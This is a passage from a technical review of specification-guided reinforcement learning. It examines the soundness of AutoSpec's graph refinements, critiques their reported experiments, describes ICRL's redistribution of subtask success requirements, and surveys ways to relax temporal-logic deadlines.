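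SeqRefine, which combines the two changes, fails when no rollout reaches the target, because ReachRefine then leaves an empty target. AvoidRefine alone might still have found a useful danger zone from the failures. Shrinking the target can also affect other edges that lead to the same vertex. ReachRefine draws the new region around arrivals along one edge, so a robot that arrives along another edge may stop in a part of the old region that is no longer part of the target.

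### AddRefine: inserting a waypoint

AddRefine splits a difficult edge in two. It takes the middle state of each successful rollout, counted in time steps, and creates a new vertex u″ with the region

β(u″) = ConvexHull(midpoints) ∩ β(e).

It then replaces the edge u → u′ with two edges, u → u″ and u″ → u′, which both keep the old safe states β(e). The base learner can train a separate policy for each half, each with a shorter distance to cover.

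Deleting the time step for u″ turns a schedule for the new graph into one for the old graph. The robot stayed within β(e) both before and after the waypoint, so it was safe all the way from u to u′ and satisfied the original edge. AddRefine therefore only adds a requirement, and it is sound wherever the waypoint lies. The intersection with β(e) serves here to remove obstacles from the waypoint rather than to ensure soundness. For example, if half the successful rollouts pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the hull of their midpoints covers the obstacle.

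Splitting an edge also loosens a threshold that applies to each edge, because success rates multiply along a path. If each half succeeds with probability 0.99, the two together succeed with probability of only about 0.98.

### PastRefine: narrowing where an edge begins

PastRefine deals with edges that succeed from some starting states and fail from others. It records where each rollout began, labels those points as successes or failures, and fits a hyperplane H (a flat boundary) between the two groups. The starting states on the successful side become the region of a new vertex u*, and the edge u* → u′ replaces u → u′. In the main description of the method, u* also receives copies of the edges that lead into u. The old vertex u stays in the graph, so its other outgoing edges can still begin anywhere in the old region.

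The pseudocode defines the new region as

b_r = {s ∈ S : H(s) ≥ 0},

and whether this is sound depends on the meaning of S. In the pseudocode, S is the list of recorded starting states. The new region is then a finite set of points inside β(u), which is sound, but a robot moving through continuous space has essentially no chance of landing exactly on one of them. Elsewhere in the paper S stands for the whole state space. Under that reading, the region is everything on one side of the boundary, including places far outside Mid. A robot could then satisfy the revised task without ever visiting Mid, and the revision would not be a refinement.

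The soundness proof assumes that the new region is part of the old one. The definition that fits both the proof and the purpose is

b_r = β(u) ∩ {s : H(s) ≥ 0}.

With this intersection, PastRefine is sound however badly the boundary fits the data, because any schedule that passes through u* works for the old graph once u* is replaced with u. A bad fit only makes the refinement less useful. For example, if the trap sits in the center of Mid, no straight line can separate it from the rest, so PastRefine must either keep some of the trap or give up some of the good states.

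PastRefine cannot repair the first edge of a task by restricting where the robot starts, because the environment determines where a run begins. If the robot has no route to its target from 10 percent of its starting positions, no policy can succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Starting test rollouts only from the other positions would raise the measured score, but not the task's satisfaction probability. The restriction can help with later edges, because an earlier policy can learn to bring the robot to a better starting position.

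### The trap example in numbers

The Start–Mid–Goal task shows how such a gain arises. Suppose the first policy reaches Mid in 95 percent of its rollouts, but 20 percent of those arrivals are in the trap. From the rest of Mid, the second policy reaches Goal 97 percent of the time. The second edge then succeeds with probability 0.80 × 0.97 = 0.776 from the states where the first policy leaves the robot, and the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.776, or about 0.737.

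With a threshold of 0.95 for each edge, AutoSpec leaves Start → Mid unchanged and tries to repair Mid → Goal. One rollout in five begins in the trap, and no policy for this edge can score above 0.80 while those starting states remain. SeqRefine changes the target and the safe states but keeps those starting states, so it cannot succeed. AddRefine also keeps them and fails. PastRefine removes those starting states, the edge's score rises to 0.97, and AutoSpec accepts the revision.

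At this point the robot behaves exactly as before. Arrivals in the trap used to count as successes on the first edge and failures on the second, and now they count as failures on the first. The first edge's success probability drops to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and the probability of completing the whole task stays at 0.76 × 0.97 ≈ 0.737.

| Stage | Start → Mid | Mid → Goal | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
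| Original specification | 0.95 | 0.776 | 0.737 |
| Trap excluded, same policies | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.737 |
| Trap excluded, first edge retrained | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.902 |

The gain comes from training the first edge again. Reaching the trap now gives no reward, so the base learner searches for a way into the rest of Mid. If it succeeds 93 percent of the time, the success probability of the whole task rises to 0.93 × 0.97, or about 0.902. Any success rate above 0.76 on the new first edge would be an improvement, but even a perfect first edge would raise the probability for the whole task only to 0.97.

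The old reward, which was given for reaching any part of Mid, could have ranked these two first policies in the wrong order. If the retrained policy still ends in the trap in 1 percent of its rollouts, it reaches some part of Mid 94 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent for the old policy. The old reward would then score the retrained policy lower, although it completes the task far more often.

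In this example, every trajectory that satisfies the original task also satisfies the refined one, because a robot that enters the trap never reaches Goal. The inequality between the two probabilities is therefore an equality for every policy, which is why the middle row of the table shows the same total as the first.

The example also shows a gap in the acceptance test. AutoSpec accepts the revision because Mid → Goal scores 0.97, before checking whether the first edge can be retrained. Afterward, the first edge scores 0.93, below the threshold of 0.95, but a single pass through the original edges would not return to it. A final measurement of the whole task would show the shortfall.

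### OrRefine: taking a detour through another region

OrRefine is for edges that the robot cannot complete directly. Suppose a task allows two routes, Start → Mid1 → Goal and Start → Mid2 → Goal, and the way from Mid1 to Goal is blocked. If Mid2 is easy to reach from Start, DiRL will choose the second route. But if Mid2 is hard to reach from Start and easy to reach from Mid1, OrRefine adds an edge from Mid1 to Mid2 so the robot can take the route Start → Mid1 → Mid2 → Goal.

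In general, for a failing edge e = u → u′, OrRefine looks for other vertices uᵢ that already have an edge eᵢ into u′. For each one, it adds a new edge and tightens an existing one:

- the new edge u → uᵢ gets the safe states β(e);
- the existing edge uᵢ → u′ gets the safe states β(e) ∩ β(eᵢ).

AutoSpec then tests whether the robot can get from u to u′ through uᵢ with a success rate above p. If the direct connection to uᵢ fails, OrRefine can also check the vertices that lead to uᵢ.

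The intended detour adds an edge without making the task more lenient, because the old graph already accepts every trajectory that follows the detour. Such a trajectory stays within β(e), the safe states of the original edge, from u to uᵢ and from uᵢ to u′. Deleting uᵢ from its schedule therefore gives a schedule that works for the old graph. In effect, the detour is an AddRefine waypoint whose region comes from elsewhere in the graph.

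The proof by Ambadkar and colleagues covers only trajectories that go from u to uᵢ and then on to u′. Once a robot reaches uᵢ along the new edge, however, the graph also lets it leave by any other edge that starts there. This can make OrRefine unsound, even for a graph that comes directly from a SpectRL formula. Consider a task with two possible first stops, A and B, and two possible last stops, X and Y:

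((achieve A ensuring AvoidWater) or (achieve B ensuring AvoidRamp)) ; (achieve X or (achieve Y ensuring AvoidWater))

The robot must keep out of the water on its way to A and off the ramp on its way to B. After that it may go to X without restriction, or to Y if it keeps out of the water. Suppose A → X fails and OrRefine repairs it with a new edge from A to B. The new edge copies the safety condition of A → X, so the robot may enter the water on its way from A to B.

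A robot could then drive over the ramp to A, through the water to B, and along a dry path to Y. The revised graph accepts this trajectory as Start → A → B → Y because each edge's condition holds, but the original formula rejects it. If A counts as the first stop, the robot must stay out of the water all the way to Y, and it drove through water to reach B. If B counts as the first stop, the robot must not use the ramp, and it used the ramp to reach A. So, at least for this formula, OrRefine relaxes the specification.

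The formulas in the paper's experiments do not have this problem, because each region that OrRefine could use for a detour has only one exit. A designer with a more complicated formula cannot rely on the theorem as stated.

### Whether a new edge can close a cycle

An abstract graph must not contain cycles, and OrRefine is the only one of the four operations that could create one. The new edge u → uᵢ creates a cycle whenever the graph already has a path from uᵢ back to u. In the simplest case, uᵢ is u itself. The pseudocode collects every vertex with an edge into u′, including u, so a literal implementation would add an edge from u to itself. The phrase "alternative parents" in the main text suggests that the program should leave u out.

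With that correction, whether OrRefine can close a cycle depends on how the software builds the graph. In the construction by Jothimurugan and colleagues, each "achieve" in the formula creates its own vertex, even if two of them name the same region. Vertices that lead into the same next vertex are then always alternatives, and none comes before another on any path. The first use of OrRefine on such a graph therefore cannot close a cycle if it considers only direct neighbors of u′.

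AutoSpec's definition of an abstract graph, however, has a single target vertex. Take the formula

achieve A ; (achieve Goal or (achieve B ; achieve Goal)).

If the software merges the two Goal vertices into one, the graph has the edges A → Goal, A → B and B → Goal. When B → Goal fails, OrRefine finds that A also leads to Goal and adds B → A. This new edge forms a cycle with A → B.

Using OrRefine repeatedly can cause the same problem without any merging. Suppose A, B and C are alternative stops that each lead to Goal. If A → Goal fails, the pseudocode adds A → B and A → C, and AutoSpec may accept the revision because the route through B works. If C → Goal fails later, OrRefine adds C → A and C → B, and the robot can now go from A to C and back. Searching further back in the graph is even riskier. Because Start leads to B, a search that continues past B could add A → Start, which forms a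 cycle with Start → A.

DiRL would not necessarily get stuck in a cycle. Its search processes each vertex once and gives every edge a weight of −log(success probability), which is never negative, so going around a cycle can't lower a route's total weight. DiRL might still train policies for edges that lead backward, and a base learner that relies on a fixed edge order could fail outright.

OrRefine would avoid both the cycles and the unsound exits if it connected u to a copy of uᵢ instead of to uᵢ itself. The copy would have the same region, one edge in from u, and one edge out to u′, with suitable safe states on each edge. Because the only way out of the copy is to u′, a robot on the detour could not leave by another exit, and no path could return to u. The original edge uᵢ → u′ could also keep its own safe states, whereas the current version imposes the extra condition on robots that reached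 uᵢ by the normal route. With this change, and with the intersection that PastRefine's proof assumes, all four operations are sound.

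## How well automatic refinement worked in experiments

Ambadkar and colleagues tested AutoSpec's refinements in simulated buildings and on a simulated robot arm. With DiRL as the base learner, success rates rose by 30 to 70 percentage points. But none of the final rates the paper gives as numbers reached the 0.99 threshold, and the one reported test with a different base learner failed.

### How the tests worked

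Most of the tests use "n-rooms", a grid of rooms joined by doors. The robot's state is its two coordinates and the angle and distance to its goal. Its action is a speed and a direction, and its movement has no randomness. If a route exists from every starting position, some policy can therefore succeed every time. A low score then means that the learner has not found such a policy, not that the threshold is impossible to meet.

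The base learner trains each edge policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard algorithm that makes small updates to a policy. Separate policies were trained for 80,000, 100,000 and 120,000 steps. Everything was repeated with five random seeds, and each edge policy was run 1,000 times to estimate its success rate.

The paper calculates the success rate for a whole task by multiplying the success rates of the edges along the best path. According to the appendix, each edge's starting positions are sampled from its source region, so this product can be too high or too low, as in the trap example. The paper does not report a count of completed runs to check this product against.

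The error bars may also understate the spread across the five seeds. The paper describes them as the mean plus or minus the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.20, a bar would extend only 0.04 in each direction.

### Tests of single operations

For each operation, Ambadkar and colleagues built a nine-room test containing the fault that the operation is meant to repair. They built separate tests for the two halves of SeqRefine.

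| Operation | Fault in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachRefine | Walls close off one room of the target region | 15% | 85% |
| AvoidRefine | The shortest route uses a narrow, dangerous passage | 30% | 75% |
| AddRefine | The route is long and crosses several rooms | 20% | 90% |
| PastRefine | Some starting states have no route to the target | 40% | 80% |
| OrRefine | A wall blocks the direct path to the goal | 0% | Plotted, no figure in the text |

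With 1,000 rollouts, the estimate of an edge's success rate is accurate to within about three percentage points, so chance variation among the rollouts cannot explain gains this large. The gains mean different things in different tests.

After AvoidRefine used the last ten states of each failed run to rule out the passage, the retrained robot took a longer route through a wider door.

For ReachRefine, the appendix describes a closed-off room. The simulator picks a goal point from the goal region, and the robot observes its distance and angle to that point. Before the refinement, some of those points would have been behind the wall. This makes more sense than the main text's description, in which the robot enters a trap inside the goal region and cannot escape. The trap cannot be the whole explanation, because a robot that reaches any part of the goal region has already finished.

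Some of the gain reported for PastRefine may come only from measuring the success rate over a smaller region. Suppose half the starting states have no route to the target and the policy succeeds from 80 percent of the others. With no change in the robot's behavior, its success rate would be 40 percent over the whole source region and 80 percent over the half that PastRefine keeps, which match the reported figures. As in the trap example, success on the whole task improves only if retraining the first edge brings the robot into the smaller region more often.

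AddRefine replaces one policy with two. If both train for as long as the original did, the refined task gets twice as much training, and some of the rise from 20 to 90 percent could come from the extra training.

The OrRefine test uses the task with two routes through Mid1 and Mid2. SeqRefine and PastRefine failed there because they had no successful runs of the direct edge to work from, but the detour through Mid2 provided a route to the goal.

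These tests show that an operation can repair a fault of the matching kind, but not how often such faults occur in specifications people write or whether the full procedure would find the right one of the four repairs.

### The 100-room buildings

In a larger test, the robot had to move through a building of 100 rooms, visiting M1 or M2, then M3, then M4 or M5, and then the goal. The abstract graph for this task has eight edges. With DiRL as the base learner, AutoSpec raised the success rate from near zero to about 60 percent. It used ReachRefine on the edge into M1, PastRefine at M3, and OrRefine to open a route through M2 where a direct path failed.

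A four-edge path that succeeds 60 percent of the time has an average success rate (geometric mean) of about 88 percent per edge, well below the 99 percent threshold.

Ambadkar and colleagues then randomized the building's layout for each seed while keeping the same task graph. Start and Goal were in opposite corners, the other regions were in random places, and each pair of neighboring rooms had a door with probability 0.5. DiRL alone had a success rate of about 20 percent. Adding AutoSpec raised it to about 60 percent according to the main text, or about 50 percent according to the appendix.

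The main text and appendix also give different figures for the hardest edges. According to the main text, refinement raised success rates on critical edges from below 20 percent to above 90 percent. According to the appendix, the main bottleneck in four of the five buildings was an edge leaving the central region, and its success rate rose from 10–15 percent to 50–70 percent. The appendix figures fit the totals better. If the robot reaches the central region 90 percent of the time and then crosses the bottleneck 50 to 70 percent of the time, it completes both steps in 45 to 63 percent of runs, before attempting the last edge.

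In some buildings, the success rate on the bottleneck edge stayed below 5 percent even after refinement. The search then switched to the other branch of the task, where the corresponding edge succeeded more than 78 percent of the time. DiRL alone had not found a usable route in those buildings.

The randomized buildings are better evidence than the nine-room tests because nobody placed a fault for AutoSpec to find. But there were only five of them, and some could have been impossible to solve. Start and Goal each fill a two-by-two block of rooms in a corner, with four possible doors to the rest of the building. Each block has a 1/16 chance of having none of these doors, so about 12 percent of such buildings would seal off Start or Goal. The chance that at least one of the five was sealed this way is about 48 percent. The paper describes the placement of regions as "maintaining a solvable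 structure" but does not mention checking that the doors leave a route. A sealed building would score zero under any method and lower both averages.

### Why the choice of base learner mattered

All of these gains came with DiRL. The other base learner was LSTS, which Shukla, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, designed to avoid wasting training on unpromising edges. DiRL trains each edge for a fixed number of steps, however badly the training is going. LSTS divides training into short bursts and decides after each one where to spend the next:

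1. It keeps a score Q for each available edge. After a burst with average reward g, the new score is αg + (1 − α)Q, where α controls how quickly old results lose weight.
2. It usually trains the edge with the highest score, but sometimes picks one at random. This is a bandit method, named after the problem of choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts.
3. When an edge's success rate reaches a required level and stops improving, LSTS adds the edges that begin where that one ends and drops any that the task no longer needs.

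On a gridworld task with keys and a door, Shukla and colleagues found that LSTS reached a 96 percent success rate after 2.7 million steps, while DiRL reached 94 percent after 5.5 million. So LSTS is not generally a weak learner, but it saves steps by neglecting edges that show little progress, and AutoSpec needs data about those edges. DiRL's fixed training budget wastes steps on hopeless edges, but it gives difficult edges a better chance of producing a few successes.

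In the 100-room test, LSTS had a success rate of zero on the edges leading to M4, M5 and the goal, so ReachRefine, AddRefine and PastRefine lacked the successful runs they need. OrRefine does not need such runs, but there was no useful detour for it to add. M3 is the only region with an edge into M4 or M5, so neither could be reached another way. A detour from M4 to the goal would have to go through M5, and the edge from M5 to the goal also had a success rate of zero.

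Ambadkar and colleagues attribute the failure to LSTS spreading its effort across all edges at once. But the published LSTS algorithm trains only the edges currently available, so the edge from M3 to M4 gets no training until the robot can reliably reach M3. The zeros may mean that LSTS never trained those edges, in which case repairing an earlier edge or training for longer might have been enough. In the gridworld experiment, LSTS needed 2.7 million steps for a graph of five edges, far more than the 80,000 to 120,000 steps per policy in the AutoSpec tests. The environments are too different for a direct comparison, but too little training is a plausible cause.

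AutoSpec needs a base learner that already succeeds some of the time, and a few successes may not be enough. In two dimensions, for instance, AddRefine needs midpoints from at least three successful runs to enclose any area. If attempts at an edge succeed 1 percent of the time, a batch of 200 rollouts has about a 68 percent chance of containing fewer than three successes. According to the paper's appendix, AutoSpec can miss a refinement that exists, especially when the success rate is very low. In the four single-operation tests with before-and-after figures, DiRL succeeded 15 to 40 percent of the time before refinement, which gave the operations plenty of successful runs.

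The paper's conclusion names both DiRL and LSTS as algorithms that AutoSpec can improve. Its reported results support this only for DiRL.

### The robot arm

The robot-arm test used PandaGym, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. The arm had to move its gripper to a red region and then to a green one without touching a wall it could not sense. AutoSpec applied ReachRefine to the first edge, removing the part of the red region behind the wall. On the second edge, PastRefine kept the part of the red region from which the arm could reach the green one. The paper plots improvements on both edges but does not state success rates in the text.

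This test extends the method from floor plans to three-dimensional movement. The state contains only six numbers, for the positions of the gripper and the goal, although Ambadkar and colleagues call it high-dimensional. Jothimurugan and colleagues had tested DiRL itself on a robot arm with 25 state variables. Convex hulls generally need many more samples as the number of dimensions grows, so success with the simpler arm is weak evidence that AutoSpec would work on the 25-variable arm.

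### Accepted revisions that score below the threshold

Because p was 0.99 in every experiment, the algorithm as printed should have discarded a revision that raised an edge's success rate from 15 to 85 percent. The paper still presents such results as successful refinements.

Averaging over seeds could explain some of the figures. If four seeds reached 99.5 percent and the fifth 27 percent, the average would be 85 percent, and AutoSpec would have accepted the revision for four of the five seeds. A whole task can also score badly because of one edge that AutoSpec could not repair, even if every accepted revision passed. Neither explanation fits the bottleneck edge in the randomized buildings, where, according to the appendix, refinements "consistently" raised the success rate to 50–70 percent.

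The simplest explanation is that the experiments used a looser rule, such as keeping any revision that improved the score. That would also fit the stated reason for choosing 0.99, to make gradual improvement visible. Under such a rule, p would determine when to revise an edge but not whether to keep the revision.

A looser rule preserves soundness but no longer guarantees that an accepted edge meets the threshold. The experiments therefore show that refinement can bring a policy much closer to its required success probability, but in no reported result does a policy reach it. With a lower threshold of 0.80, the ReachRefine and AddRefine results would pass, the AvoidRefine result would fail, and the PastRefine result would be right at the threshold.

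Noisy environments could make a high threshold even harder to reach. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes a graded reward for a related way of specifying tasks. When outcomes are random, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can earn more reward than one that always succeeds by a narrow margin. A learner could then maximize its reward and still miss the threshold. The n-rooms tests would not reveal this problem because they have no random slip.

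### Comparisons still to make

The experiments compare DiRL alone with DiRL plus AutoSpec, and the combination trains more policies. In the 100-room tests, AutoSpec trained four to seven additional edges per seed. A fairer comparison would give DiRL the same amount of extra training on the original graph. Another would add waypoints at random, to test whether the recorded rollouts help AutoSpec choose better regions.

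Success rates alone cannot show what a refinement contributed. In the AvoidRefine test, for instance, the robot might have found the wider door with more training and no new danger zone. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) examines policies trained with different kinds of logic-based reward. Some had the same task return and outcome, reaching the goal without falling into a hole, but differed in how much of the specification their behavior triggered. A policy can satisfy a safety rule by never entering the situation the rule covers.

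As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the AutoSpec experiments. A replication should not need much computing power, since the original experiments ran on a laptop processor without a graphics card.

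## Changing what is required of each subtask or of the whole task

AutoSpec applies the same success threshold to every edge, although a designer usually cares only whether the whole task succeeds often enough. If one stretch of a route proves harder than expected, the robot can sometimes compensate by completing the other stretches more reliably, or it can take another route. Iterative Compositional Reinforcement Learning (ICRL), the loop that Neary and colleagues ran in their labyrinth, makes both kinds of adjustment, keeping the requirement on the whole task fixed while changing what it requires of each part. If no adjustment works, the designer can still relax the whole task's requirement, but success then means less.

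### Subsystems and the high-level model

ICRL divides a task among subsystems. Each subsystem c has four parts:

- **entry conditions** I_c, the states in which it may start;
- **exit conditions** F_c, the states that count as success;
- **a time limit** T_c;
- **a policy** π_c.

The designer supplies each subsystem's entry states, exit states and time limit T_c, and the base learner supplies its policy. From every entry state, the policy must reach an exit state within T_c steps with probability at least p_c, the subsystem's requirement.

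The subsystems must also be defined so that, for any two of them, either all the exit states of the first are entry states of the second or none are. Otherwise, whether the second could start would depend on which exit state the first reached.

A meta-policy chooses which subsystem to run next. ICRL plans it with a high-level model, a small Markov decision process whose actions are the subsystems. Each state of the model stands for all the environment states in which the same subsystems can start. Running subsystem c leads to the next such state with probability p_c and to a failure state with probability 1 − p_c. The gridworld labyrinth has 1,600 states, but the model represents only the points where the twelve subsystems meet. Once each p_c is fixed, a standard planning algorithm can find the best meta-policy without running the robot.

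The model is useful because of a theorem. If every subsystem meets its requirement from every entry state, then for any meta-policy μ,

Pr(robot reaches the target under μ) ≥ Pr(model reaches its goal under μ).

For a single chain of subtasks, this is the product bound described earlier. The full proof also covers meta-policies that branch, by listing every sequence of subsystems that leads to the goal and showing that each is at least as likely in the environment as in the model. Each run can follow at most one of these sequences, so their probabilities can be added and the inequality holds for the total. A subsystem that the meta-policy never uses can have a requirement of zero, which it meets without any training.

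### Choosing the requirements

The designer states an allowed failure probability δ for the whole task, which is 0.05 in the labyrinth. ICRL then looks for the smallest subtask requirements that are strong enough:

minimize Σ p_c, with every p_c between 0 and 1,

such that some meta-policy reaches the model's goal with probability at least 1 − δ.

To express the second line in equations, ICRL introduces a variable x(s, c) ≥ 0, the expected number of times the meta-policy runs subsystem c in model state s. For every state s except the goal and the failure state,

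Σ_c x(s, c) = [1 if s is the start, otherwise 0] + Σ x(s′, c′)·p_c′,

where the last sum covers every subsystem c′ that leads from some state s′ to s. In words, the meta-policy leaves each state as often as it arrives there. The same kind of sum for arrivals at the goal must be at least 1 − δ. The equations multiply two unknowns, x and p, which makes the problem harder than ordinary linear programming. Neary and colleagues used a commercial solver, Gurobi, that finds the best solution overall.

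On a chain of n subtasks, the sum of the requirements is smallest when each is set to (1 − δ)^(1/n). With an overall requirement of 0.95, four subtasks need about 0.987 each, for a sum of 3.949, and five need about 0.990 each, for a sum of 4.949. Before any training, ICRL therefore selects the route with the fewest subsystems, regardless of how dangerous they are.

Training supplies the missing information. In each round, ICRL picks the subsystem that is furthest below its requirement, trains it for 50,000 steps and estimates its success rate σ̂_c from 300 rollouts. It then solves the problem again with two kinds of bound:

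- **Lower bound:** p_c ≥ σ̂_c, because there is no reason to require less than a subsystem already achieves.
- **Upper bound:** p_c ≤ σ̂_c, but only after a subsystem has used up its training budget. The budget stands in for evidence that the policy has stopped improving.

The objective also changes to Σ (p_c − σ̂_c), the total improvement still needed. The estimates σ̂_c are fixed at this point, so subtracting them does not change which solution is best, and any change in the requirements comes from the bounds.

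Both bounds treat the estimates as exact, so an unlucky batch of rollouts at the end of a subsystem's budget can rule out a route that was good enough.

### The labyrinth run

In the labyrinth, the robot starts in the top left corner and must reach the bottom left corner with probability at least 0.95. Each action has a 10 percent chance of producing the result of a different action, which is dangerous next to lava. The most direct route goes down through the lava rooms and uses subsystems 0, 4, 5 and 9. A detour avoids the lava and uses subsystems 1, 3, 8, 10 and 11.

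| Subsystem | Route | Requirement after 600,000 steps | Requirement after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lava | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | Lava | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 5 and 9 | Lava | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 8 and 10 | Detour | 0 | 0.99 |
| 11 | Detour | 0.57 | 0.99 |

The first column of requirements is consistent with subsystems 5 and 9 already succeeding in every test. Their lower bounds would then be 1, so the requirements for subsystems 0 and 4 would have to multiply to 0.95, and an equal split gives √0.95, or about 0.975 each. The 0.57 for subsystem 11 is harder to explain, because the lava route does not use that subsystem. The figure may be a lower bound left over from earlier training, although the paper describes only the four subsystems on the lava route as trained by then.

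Subsystem 4, which crosses the upper lava room, never reached its requirement. It trained for its full budget of 500,000 steps, or ten rounds, and its estimated success rate stalled at 0.88. By then, ICRL had used 800,000 steps in total.

The upper bound of 0.88 on subsystem 4 then ruled out the lava route, which could not reach 0.95 even if its other three subsystems never failed. The solver switched to the detour and split the requirement equally among its five subsystems, at about 0.99 each. Once the subsystems had learned to meet these requirements, the predicted success rate of the whole task rose above 0.95 and the loop stopped.

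Without the upper bound, ICRL would have kept training subsystem 4. Given the estimates of 0.95 and 0.88 for subsystems 0 and 4, the lava route needed a total improvement of only about 0.12. The detour needed a total improvement of more than 4, because most of its subsystems had not yet been trained. The objective measures the missing success probability but ignores how hard it is to gain, so it favors a route that needs little improvement even though further training may never achieve it.

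A smaller shortfall would not have required a new route. If subsystem 4's success probability had stalled at 0.96, for instance, ICRL could have raised the requirement on subsystem 0 to about 0.99 and kept the route through the lava.

Neary and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random seeds, and every run met the overall requirement by 1.4 million steps. The runs ended up taking the detour whether subsystem 4 learned to cross the lava room about 80 percent of the time or never learned to cross it.

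The model's predictions closely matched the measured success rates, probably because the experiments estimated σ̂_c as an average over entry states. Averages were therefore good enough for planning in this labyrinth, but the match does not test the theorem's worst-case guarantee.

### Rolling balls, camera images and reused rooms

A second version of the labyrinth uses a physics simulator. The agent rolls a ball by pushing it in any horizontal direction, and the state consists of the ball's position and velocity. To enter or leave a subtask, the ball must be within half a meter of a given point and moving at no more than half a meter per second. As before, ICRL started with the lava route, then dropped it and learned the detour.

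The yes-or-no reward was too sparse for the rolling ball, so the agent also lost reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the exit. This gave it an incentive to end the attempt early by rolling into the lava, so Neary and colleagues added a large penalty for touching lava. ICRL still compares each subsystem's success rate with its requirement, so a policy that earns a high reward but often fails does not pass.

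*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that cannot observe their full state. In the new experiment, the agent saw only a small color image of its immediate surroundings. Subsystem 4 reached an estimated success rate of 0.94, and the model predicted 0.91 for the whole lava route. ICRL switched to the detour here too.

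This decision was close. If the estimate of 0.94 comes from 300 rollouts, as in the first experiment, its exact 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.96. The true success probability in the lava room may have been high enough, provided the other three subsystems were nearly perfect. A mistake here would only have led to extra training, because there was a second route. In a building with one route, the same estimate could have led ICRL to report that the task was infeasible.

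The 2023 paper also tested whether subsystems can be reused. It arranged the same six rooms into four different labyrinths and gave each policy the ball's position relative to the room's entrance, so that a policy trained in one labyrinth would work in another. Training for the first labyrinth took 150,000 steps and produced three subsystems. The second labyrinth needed one new subsystem and reused two. In the fourth, ICRL found a route made entirely of rooms it had already learned and, without taking any steps there, predicted that the route would meet the 0.95 requirement. The prediction relies on each reused room behaving exactly as before and having the same set of states in which the ball can enter.

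### What redistribution cannot repair

ICRL's revisions leave the task and its overall threshold unchanged, so they are neither refinements nor relaxations. The requirement on one subsystem can fall from 0.97 to 0.88 only because the plan no longer depends on that subsystem.

This makes ICRL safe without soundness proofs for individual revisions, but it also limits what the method can fix. ICRL never redraws an entry or exit condition. In the Start–Mid–Goal task, it would find that Mid → Goal falls short, train that edge until the budget ran out, and then look for another route. There isn't one, so ICRL would report failure, whereas AutoSpec could remove the trap from Mid. However, AutoSpec cannot lower the requirement on a hard edge in exchange for a higher one elsewhere. A loop could combine the two methods by first redrawing regions and then redistributing requirements over the new graph.

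ICRL ends either with a plan that meets the requirement or with the finding that none is possible within the training budgets. In the second case, Neary and colleagues suggest larger budgets, more subtasks or a lower δ. The last suggestion appears to be a slip, because the required probability is 1 − δ and the designer would need to raise δ to lower it. For example, the lava route in the first experiment, with a success probability of about 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.84, would have passed with δ = 0.2.

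Raising δ lowers the required success probability without changing the specification, whereas relaxation changes the specification itself. Raising δ is also easy to describe, because the robot now has to succeed in 80 percent of runs instead of 95.

### Why relax a specification

When a task is impossible, a yes-or-no reward for completing it cannot distinguish better policies from worse ones. Suppose a robot must deliver parcels to four rooms and one of the rooms is sealed off. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of zero, so a policy that makes three deliveries scores the same as one that never moves. If the specification allows the robot to skip the sealed room, the two policies receive different scores and learning can begin.

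Cai and colleagues add the practical argument that robots meet blocked paths and terrain the designer did not know about, and that doing something useful is then better than stopping.

Relaxation also helps with some tasks that are possible. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes tasks with words such as "always" and "eventually", over runs that may never end. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal performance on all but the simplest LTL tasks after a finite number of interactions with the environment. The survey reports that researchers have still made progress by deriving rewards from relaxed readings of the formulas. Some relaxation therefore happens before anyone measures whether the policy falls short.

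### Longer time windows

Deadlines are natural to relax because finishing a task late is often better than not finishing it. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) expresses the relaxation as a number τ added to the deadline. For example, "visit A for two consecutive steps between times 1 and 3" becomes "visit A for two consecutive steps between times 1 and 3 + τ". A positive τ is the extra time allowed, and a negative τ tightens the deadline.

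In their method, the agent must satisfy the relaxed task with at least a chosen probability in every training episode. The relaxed task must also fit within the total time of the original. For example, a drone that picks up a parcel late must make up the time on the delivery. The agent explores freely as long as a lower bound on its chance of finishing stays above the required probability. When an action would take the bound below that level, the agent heads for the next unfinished part of the task instead. To calculate the bound, the designer must know in advance which outcomes of each action are sufficiently likely.

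A more recent method comes from Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*. It lets deadlines slip only when the robot cannot move fast enough to meet them. The learner proposes a velocity v, and a filter adds a correction u that keeps the robot on schedule. The filter tracks the robot's spare time b, which is the time left before the most urgent deadline minus the longest time the remaining travel could take. At each step it solves

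minimize ‖u‖² + K·ε

subject to db/dt + κ·b ≥ −ε and ‖v + u‖ ≤ the robot's top speed.

Here κ is a positive constant, ε is the slack and K is a large penalty for using it. Without slack, the first constraint keeps the spare time from falling below zero. With slack, the spare time can fall no lower than −ε/κ, because at that value the constraint no longer allows b to decrease. Yüksel and colleagues conclude that the robot is at most ε/κ time steps late.

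This bound does not tell the designer the maximum delay before the run, because the filter sets the slack ε itself, with no upper limit. The slack can also change from step to step, in which case the bound depends on its largest value in the run.

In one simulated test, the robot had to visit one of two moving chargers at least once in every 90-step window, and it met this requirement 99.56 percent of the time during training. In a harder simulated test with two randomly moving targets and one moving charger, the rate was 95.2 percent. Most of the violations were late arrivals, but the paper gives no figures for how late. The robot was also unusually easy to control, since it could move in any direction without turning first.

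### Dropped subtasks

If a longer deadline is not enough, the designer may have to drop part of the task. Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2022), in *Temporal Relaxation of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications for Resilient Control Synthesis*, measure both kinds of concession on one scale from 0 to 1. Their method covers two basic demands:

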